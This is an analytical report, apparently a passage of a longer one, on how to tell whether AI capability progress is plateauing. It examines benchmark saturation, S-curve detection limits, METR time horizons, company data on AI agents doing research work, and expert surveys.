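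The equal weights are a matter of judgement, and the total can hide a serious gap. A system could score 90 overall but zero for remembering anything new from one week to the next, and for a job that depends on that ability, the zero would matter more than the total. These scores are for models from 2025 and earlier, so they probably understate how well the best 2026 models reason.

### Learning after training ends

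The zero for storing memories is consistent with Sutton's objection that language models stop learning after training. Yuan Cao, who runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, made a related criticism when he told the publication Transformer that a model with fixed architecture and parameters can recombine what it knows but cannot produce truly new ideas by itself. He wants to combine language models with programs that manipulate explicit concepts.

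His company's early demonstration is inconclusive. Its system proposed a strong, light and flexible material with a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers. Scientists had already published work on such structures, so neither design was necessarily original.

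ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence on short-term learning. Nobody retrains the model during a game, so it has to keep whatever it learns about the rules in its context. Astra's near-perfect score suggests that well-managed context can replace parameter changes during a small game. A job produces far more experience than a game, and much of it is hard to write down.

An ordinary transformer can be updated after training, but catastrophic forgetting remains a problem. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write notes on new passages and then update its parameters using those notes. Its accuracy on questions about the passages, answered without seeing them, rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it learned from more passages one after another, its accuracy on questions about the earlier ones fell. Continual learning is therefore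 still unsolved for current models, but these results don't show that solving it requires a different architecture, because a better way of updating the same network might be enough.

### Learning from less data

The other gap critics often cite is in learning efficiency, also called sample efficiency. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens are roughly 10,000 times the 100 million or so words a child encounters by the early teens. Children also learn by seeing, touching and acting, which a word count leaves out.

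Some of this gap comes from training methods. The BabyLM Challenge asked researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words. The winning design, a modified transformer, scored higher on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions of words, according to the 2023 findings by Warstadt and colleagues. The tests focused mainly on grammar and basic understanding, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn science or programming from so little text.

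The proposed replacements have not been shown to need less data either. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess without human examples but played tens of millions of games against itself. Transformer reports that world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, will need much more data than they have now. Some start-ups collect this data by paying people to film themselves doing housework. One of Meta's world models helped a robot move objects it had never seen, which is a promising sign of generalisation, but only on a narrow range of tasks.

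Learning from scratch is also different from learning a new task after pretraining. ARC-AGI-3 measures the latter, and with OpenAI's harness, Astra needed about as many actions as people did. If similar results appear in longer, messier tasks, the huge amount of pretraining data will be a reason to look for methods that need less data, but not evidence that the finished model learns slowly.

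## Detecting a slowdown in capability trends

Researchers have to compare test scores over several years to tell whether a model family has peaked. During that time, new models replace old ones, and new tests replace those that have become too easy. These changes can hide a real slowdown for months or make one seem to appear when there is none.

### Flat scores and exhausted tests

Scores on a popular benchmark tend to rise fast and then level off. The models may have stopped improving, or the benchmark may have too few unsolved questions left to measure further improvement.

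Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how often benchmarks stop distinguishing between models. They selected 60 text-only benchmarks from the tests in 61 reports that developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 and from other tests, many of them widely cited. They call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the test's ceiling. If the scores are close but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again.

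Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S is near 1 when the gap is small compared with random error and near 0 when it is large. S was at least 0.7, which the team calls high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those 29.

The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't measure how close the models are to a perfect score. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 91%. The formula gives an S of about 0.94. If the two scores were 32% and 31%, S would be 0.98, even though the best model would get about two-thirds of the questions wrong. The 29 benchmarks may therefore include some on which scores have stagnated well short of perfect, as they would if capabilities had really peaked.

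"Nearly half" is a rough figure because the count depends on how the team estimates random error. To stop very large tests from dominating, the team treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If all 10,000 questions counted, the gap between 92% and 91% would give an S of 0.002 instead of 0.94. When the team checked the effect of counting every question, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although their ranking stayed much the same.

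Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less likely to be saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

Mistakes in a test can also produce a plateau. Akhtar's team cites OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rejected correct solutions to many of the tasks that models kept failing. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, so scores that level off near 90% are not evidence that the models have reached a limit.

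### Why an S-curve looks exponential until late

Suppose that ability itself is going to level off. A simple description is the logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens:

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

In the S-curve L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. Early on, the curve resembles the exponential E(t) = K · e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing L by E gives L/E = 1 − L/K, so the fraction by which the S-curve falls below the exponential equals the fraction of the ceiling it has reached.

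For example, suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months at first but can never exceed 100 hours.

| Month | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 hours | 5.9 hours | 6% |
| 4 | 12.5 hours | 11.1 hours | 11% |
| 8 | 25 hours | 20 hours | 20% |
| 12 | 50 hours | 33.3 hours | 33% |
| 16 | 100 hours | 50 hours | 50% |

If measurements can be off by 20%, nobody can detect the slowdown until models reach about 20 hours, a fifth of the ceiling, no matter how many doublings came before. Models reach half the ceiling eight months later.

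Real measurements are often less precise than that. In data published by Epoch AI, the task length that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half the time is estimated at 289 minutes, with a confidence interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. The lower end is 62% below the estimate, so one model's result might not reveal a bend even past the halfway point. Combining results from many models reduces the random error, but observers still have to fit the exponential to the same data, and the fitted curve can hide part of the bend by growing a little more slowly throughout.

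### Joining many tests into one series

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models and tests on one scale, so it doesn't depend on any single test. Suppose a model scores 95% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1 in the ECI's formula, the model's capability is 3 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's, so the tests are 5 units apart. If a later model scores 50% on the hard test, its capability is 2 units higher than the first model's. The same improvement would raise the score on the easy test only from 95% to 99%.

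Ho and colleagues joined 38 benchmarks in this way using 1,324 scores from 179 models, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests because few models have done well on them yet. The latest part of the series, where a slowdown would first appear, is therefore the least certain.

### How soon a change of pace shows up

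Ho's team simulated a sudden acceleration to see how quickly the method would detect it. In their example, capability rises steadily from 2020, then twice as fast from 2027. Each simulated model gets noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers then fit two joined straight lines to the best models' estimated capabilities, estimating the date of the break as part of the fit, and report an acceleration if the second line is steep enough compared with the first.

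With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling two to three months after it began. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. When the researchers simulated no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a real doubling happened in 20 of 100 periods and the method caught them all, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so most of its alarms would be wrong. Ho's team recommends using it only to flag changes for further investigation.

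The three-month figure is for detecting a doubling in the rate of progress; no slowdown was simulated. A halving would take longer to detect because it is a smaller change. If the index rises 15 points a year, a doubling adds 15 points a year, while a halving removes only 7.5. When models arrive at a steady rate, the uncertainty in a fitted slope is inversely proportional to the observation time to the power 1.5, so detecting half the difference takes about 1.6 times as long, which would be nearly five months.

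A series that includes only record-setting models also gains fewer data points as progress slows, which is when researchers most need them. If progress stopped, the series would end at the last record, and a line fitted to it would still slope upwards.

In the real data, Ho's team found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of their threshold of a twofold change. A later analysis by Epoch AI put the break at 8 April 2024 and found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The analysis covered 149 models, only 17 of which set records. Its 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. So even with 20 months of data after the break, Epoch could date a near-doubling only to within 17 months, and a smaller change would be harder to date.

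In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested the finding on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. Three measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics tests. For these, the best fit was one straight line for non-reasoning models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests the reason is that developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

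Like the simulations, this analysis tested for acceleration. Epoch required five of the eight curves to bend upwards or not at all, and a sixth could only rise or fall steadily. Only the other two, the piecewise line and the split between reasoning and other models, could have revealed a slower recent trend. One of Epoch's checks would help detect slowdowns, though. It carried the latest record forward day by day, so a long wait for the next record appears as a flat stretch.

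The 2024 acceleration also came while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat, so a stall in base models need not slow a capability index.

### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR measures AI progress in units of human working time. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve gives a 50% chance of success. A model with a four-hour horizon should complete about half the tasks that take people four hours, however long the model itself takes.

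The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but its doubling time depends on where the trend starts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's figures, gives the original estimate as seven months. In January, METR (2026) released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and its estimates of the doubling time became shorter.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
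|---|---|---|
| 2019, original suite | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2023, revised suite | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024, revised suite | 89 days | 17 times |

The last two rows describe the same models over different periods. Someone who compared an 89-day estimate with a later one based on a longer period could wrongly report a slowdown.

The forum post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a large enough share of computing budgets that developers could no longer expand it faster than their total compute. But METR ran short of long tasks just as the slowdown was predicted to begin. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even the revised suite as nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR later measured a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with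 a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. A model that completes half of such tasks on average would complete at least four of the five 19% of the time. If METR recorded the next two models as "at least 16 hours" as well, its chart would look flat even if the horizon had grown tenfold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that METR skips some releases, so a gap in the chart may reflect its workload.

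METR published an extended task suite on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new suite can measure further growth, but a single average over all its tasks could rise more slowly just because more of them required judgement. Time horizons measured on companies' own work also seem to grow more slowly, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

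Estimates of how long people take are less certain for longer tasks, because fewer people can spend days on a test. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

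If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. The best models' time horizons would then be underestimated, and the trend would seem to slow as models reached those tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### Comparing slopes before and after a date

Anthropic reports a related test in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's evaluations. The company fits one line to scores on its version of the ECI from before a chosen date and another to later scores, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose 15 points a year before the date and 30 points a year afterwards, the slope ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 would indicate a slowdown, and one near 0 a plateau.

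In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports a ratio of about 1.7 from the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. METR, which had access to unreleased models, later estimated 1.9 for the period since October 2025. Thomas reports in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that METR's estimate has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and varies further with the choice of method.

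The interval excludes 1, which is good evidence that Anthropic's index sped up. The same test might not detect a slowdown. If most of the uncertainty comes from the short recent period and stays the same size, a true ratio of 0.5 would give an interval from about 0.1 to 1.4. That interval includes 1, so after a year of half-speed progress, Anthropic could not rule out that the pace was unchanged. To detect a peak with this ratio, a company would need a longer recent period, more models or more precise tests.

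### What else can change the slope

Capability scales have no natural units, so a ten-point gain on the ECI doesn't have a fixed meaning the way a ten-kilogram gain does. Ho's team found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with capability on their scale, so 0.55 units, about a year's progress, multiplies the horizon by 7.6. Suppose a model starts with a ten-hour horizon, and progress on that scale is normal for a year and then halves. The horizon grows by 66 hours in the first year and by about 134 hours in the second, so the same slowdown looks like a speedup when measured in hours.

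| | Gain in capability | Horizon at the end | Gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.55 units | 76 hours | 66 |
| Second year | 0.275 units | 210 hours | 134 |

Progress halves on one scale and doubles on the other. Neither description is wrong, and a slope ratio inherits whichever scale the researcher picked.

Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of task length aren't equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model family improving at a constant rate would get through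 the easy stretch quickly and then appear to slow down.

Whether progress has halved depends on the units used to measure it, but this objection is much weaker against a claim that progress has stopped. If new models are no better than old ones, any scale that ranks models correctly will show no gain. A finding of no improvement for two years therefore doesn't depend on the units, provided the tests could have detected an improvement.

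**Researchers design benchmarks in response to current models.** They want tests that distinguish between those models, and often tests of the abilities developers are working on. Many of the tests added around 2024 covered mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which were the strengths of the new reasoning models. This change in the tests may explain part of the acceleration. WeirdML's steady trend is consistent with that explanation, but also with Epoch's. A shift towards tests of judgement could create a false slowdown in the same way.

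When Ho's team dropped benchmarks at random, the average pace stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. Models also scored only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers advertise than on others, a difference that could be chance. These checks support the long-run trend more than any particular break in it. To check whether a break is real, researchers could run old and new models on the same tests, using ones that none of the models has nearly mastered.

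**Outsiders see only released models.** Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models could be read as making one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise improving at the old rate. Evidence from the internal models makes a lasting acceleration much more likely. If a company held back its best models, its public models would seem to stop improving even while its research continued. Companies can also bunch releases together or spread them out for commercial reasons, so the date training finished is a better basis for a trend.

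The ECI rises over time partly because developers use more compute and partly because they use it more efficiently. Ho's team separated the two effects by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same methods. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed constant. The uncertainty is large, with estimates ranging from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

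By the central estimate, if extra compute suddenly stopped helping, the index would still rise at a little over half its usual pace of 0.55 units. It would slow by the same amount if extra compute still helped as much as before but developers stopped adding it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to plot capability against training compute for models made with one recipe. They can rarely do this with public data. Epoch's published table, for example, gives no training compute for o1, o3 or Claude Opus 4.5. According to Thomas, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main reason for Anthropic's acceleration, but found it harder to separate the contributions of AI assistance, data and better methods.

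### The minimum data for a plateau claim

A credible claim that a model family has reached a plateau needs at least:

- several tests on which the best models score well above chance and well below the maximum, with the questions they fail checked for errors;
- results for old and new models on the same tests, with the same harness and the same inference compute;
- every large model the developer trained in the period, including unreleased ones and ones that set no record, with the date on which training finished;
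- the compute that went into pretraining and reinforcement learning for each model;
- a starting date for the supposed slowdown that the researchers chose before seeing the results, and a false-alarm rate from simulations that include slowdowns.

The number of models needed to detect a slowdown depends on its size. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months, each ECI score has a standard error of 2 points, and the index had been rising exactly 15 points a year. The table gives the fewest models for which the expected change in slope would be at least two standard errors.

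| New pace | Models since the slowdown | Time from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points a year | 3 | 6 months |
| 7.5 points a year | 4 | 9 months |
| 12 points a year | 8 | 21 months |

Even under ideal conditions, a halving of the pace would pass the two-standard-error test only slightly more than half the time after four models. Real cases would need more data, because researchers also have to estimate the earlier pace and because errors in the tests affect several models at once. A developer with two disappointing models in six months can't yet tell a plateau from bad luck.

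## Evidence from AI at work inside companies

A model family could keep scoring higher on tests without becoming more useful at work. Test designers choose tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can mark, and developers can train models for such tasks. Employees give models whatever work their job requires, including vague requests and problems that nobody knows how to solve. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how their agents handle this kind of work. The figures cover AI research and engineering, so they are weak evidence about other jobs.

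### What OpenAI and Google recorded

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

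The November update, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that they answered 72% of technical questions successfully, and that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Test scores and success at work were therefore rising together, which is some evidence that the gains on tests did not come only from training for tests.

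Google was more cautious in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI was taking over some parts of the work. Google also published success rates by task length, but for only one period, so they cannot show a trend.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam thinks these figures undermine forecasts based on METR's time horizons. In September, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he argued that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest and shows no sign of runaway acceleration. In November, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he added numbers from Google and newer ones from OpenAI. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty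 tools.

Naam estimates benchmark performance by converting capability-index scores into METR horizons, using a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon. This gives about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-work horizon, and about 6 hours for Google, 41 times its real-work horizon. An error in the conversion is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the index would have to overstate the model by about 25 points, or roughly a year and a half of progress. METR's own 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, about 4 hours, is also 15 times Naam's real-work horizon for OpenAI.

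A difference in how people estimate human time could explain much more. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher working on familiar code, a task estimated at 16 minutes might take an outsider up to 2 hours 40 minutes. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. Tenfold is the top of Naam's range, though, so the real gap is probably larger.

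A constant difference in human times would not affect the growth rate. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. The published percentages for March and October allow a rough check if we assume that a curve like METR's fits them and that typical tasks in OpenAI's two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
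|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both rows come from the same four percentages. The 80% row is less certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. By Naam's rule, growth of 16.4 index points a year would double the benchmark horizon about every 3.7 months. Real-work horizons therefore seem to be growing a little more slowly than the benchmark horizon when measured at 50% success, and far more slowly when measured at 80%.

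One likely reason is that some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15% of requests fail whatever the agent does, it must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 25% fail, no agent can reach 80%. Naam's adjustment tries to allow for such requests, and he reports that uncertainty about it doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

Noah Smith, who published the September essay, replied that Naam's case rests on many assumptions and that people will have to wait and see. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing so too. He also acknowledges that METR and the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, had expected real work to be harder than benchmarks. His figures are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate the length of task a researcher can hand to AI and expect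 to get back finished. They are weaker evidence that ability is growing slowly, because that result depends heavily on the 80% threshold.

### How delegation changes the success rate

OpenAI warns that its success rates may have changed partly because researchers changed what they delegated. This could make progress look faster or slower than it was. Suppose agents do only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing code for running models:

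| | Success at monitoring | Success at coding | Monitoring's share of tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 79% | 25% | 40% | 47% |
| Same agents, easier mix | 79% | 25% | 60% | 57% |
| Better agents, harder mix | 89% | 35% | 20% | 46% |

Both effects seem to be present at OpenAI. In January, its agents wrote mostly research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and monitoring, which agents are good at, had grown noticeably. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this second effect, though a four-hour task in October could still be harder than a four-hour task in March.

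People also changed how they use agents. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. A researcher with four agents can give each one less attention, and may try ideas too speculative to spend a day on personally. More of those attempts will fail, even if the agents are as good as before.

Combining the September and November figures could also make a stricter definition of success look like a slowdown. The September report counted some tasks as successful even though people had stepped in, whereas TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) describes the November figures as covering work done without human intervention. Under that definition, a task doesn't count as a success if a researcher corrects the agent after ten minutes to save time, even if the agent would have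 found the mistake itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI about individual tasks, but it let METR examine its internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR received data on training and compute, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models.

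METR concluded that, by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It did not rule out a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain. If both central estimates are right, progress without AI's contribution to the acceleration would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

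Others attribute less of the acceleration to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's view that training compute was not the cause, if Anthropic spent the extra money on something else, such as staff or experiments.

Anthropic's employees estimated much larger effects on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had warned in its May review of an earlier Anthropic staff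 survey that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

The two numbers are compatible, however. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. The company then works about twice as fast, and the work that AI doesn't speed up takes more than 90% of the new total time.

Readers can check little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and without seeing it, readers cannot judge whether METR chose the best one.

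METR's finding most relevant to a plateau is that it saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the evaluation. Mowshowitz takes the finding as a sign that research could soon accelerate much further, but he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes would help other companies speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

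In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that, in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Outsiders who relied on the public report would have underestimated how close Anthropic might be to its own threshold.

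METR's main measurement is still a trend in test scores. METR warns that this trend may exaggerate the real improvement, because the test tasks are easy to check and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's success rates are more direct evidence about ordinary work, despite the problems with delegation.

### Why usefulness can lag behind ability

Tests rarely include the time it takes to check an agent's work. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours. The researcher lets an agent try it first, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent failed. If checking takes c hours and the agent succeeds with probability p, the researcher spends c + 6(1 − p) hours on average.

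| Agent's success rate | With 1 hour of checking | With 2 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.2 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 35% | 4.9 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 80% | 2.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The first two success rates are OpenAI's for four-to-eight-hour tasks in March and October. If checking takes two hours, the agent wastes the researcher's time at the March rate and saves only about six minutes at the October rate, which is nearly three times as high. Someone who measured only the time saved would see almost no benefit from a much better model. Halving the checking time would save another hour without changing the model.

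TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. Agents also remain weak at research judgement and planning experiments. Some of these weaknesses may shrink with scale, and better tools or clearer instructions might fix others.

Safety rules can also reduce use. After OpenAI found signs in August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it restricted where the model could run. In the following week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Someone measuring progress by use alone could have mistaken the drop for a loss of interest in the model.

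Records of work can also reveal contributions that benchmarks miss, such as an agent's suggestions about what to work on, which a success rate for assigned tasks would not show. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones.

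To find out why its AI is becoming more useful only slowly, a company could give the same stored requests to an old model and a new one, with the same tools and people checking the results. If the new model does no better on a large enough sample, the model has probably stopped improving at that work. If it does better but researchers finish no more projects, the company should look for the cause in checking, computing capacity or the parts of the job that agents don't do.

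## Expert surveys and the record of predicted plateaus

People who can't check a company's records often rely on expert opinion. Researchers have made public predictions about scaling for years, and many are now old enough to compare with what happened. Surveys and expert panels cover more people, but their questions are often vague.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the most quoted survey in March 2025, alongside a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, who came from the society's wider community, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

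The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

News stories usually describe the result as 76% of 475 researchers, but respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the questions on general intelligence drew a similar share, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people. Random error would then be about 5 to 7 percentage points either way, too little to overturn the majority. Self-selection could matter more, since people with strong opinions about general intelligence may have been keener to answer. AAAI gives the same warning about its embodied AI results.

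An answer of "unlikely" can also leave a substantial chance of general intelligence. Suppose half of the 76% meant a probability of 20%, the other half meant 5%, and everyone else put it at 60%. The average would be about 24%, and a developer could reasonably spend a lot of money on those odds. Respondents could also expect scaling to keep producing more useful models for years without reaching general intelligence, so the survey is not a forecast of a plateau.

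### What counts as a current approach

The larger problem is that the phrase "current AI approaches" is ambiguous. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* paraphrased it as adding computing power and data to current models, which sounds like pretraining. But the survey's phrase could also cover reinforcement learning, long reasoning and software tools. A respondent who doubted pretraining alone would be enough, but expected it to succeed with reasoning training added, could have answered either way.

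The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, as reasoning models were arriving. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel's report discusses these models but still describes current designs as weak at long-term planning, continual learning and remembering past events. Survey respondents may have had different systems in mind. Reasoning training is now standard, so the same question would now cover a different set of methods.

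This ambiguity is older than the survey. In its list of arguments, *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), the research group AI Impacts defined "current methods" as known techniques that need no "qualitatively new ideas", and acknowledged that this was imprecise. Reinforcement learning and language models both existed in 2019, but it is a matter of opinion whether combining them to train reasoning counts as a qualitatively new idea, and whether today's systems bear on the listed arguments.

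The AAAI survey also asked how much of a system would have to consist of symbolic techniques, such as formal logic, for it to reason at a human level, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. A few months later, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while working in ordinary language, without a formal proof system. That result counts against the majority view, at least for competition mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about planning or everyday reasoning.

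Several panel members discussed the subject again that December in a video from AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), but this was not a second survey. A useful repeat of the survey would ask separately about pretraining alone and the full range of current methods, specify a date, and ask for a probability.

### Two Stanford reports that seem to disagree

Stanford University runs the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the report's 12 main conclusions. The first is that scaling compute and data drove the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints", which is moving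 the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute.

*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new high-quality data are scarce, that compute for the largest models costs too much, and that the panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to matter more in the next phase. The panel also found that AI's benefits do not yet show up in economic statistics or company returns. This finding is about economic returns, so it could be true even if models are still improving quickly.

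Seven months earlier, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) had begun its list of findings with "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating". Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) also runs AI100.

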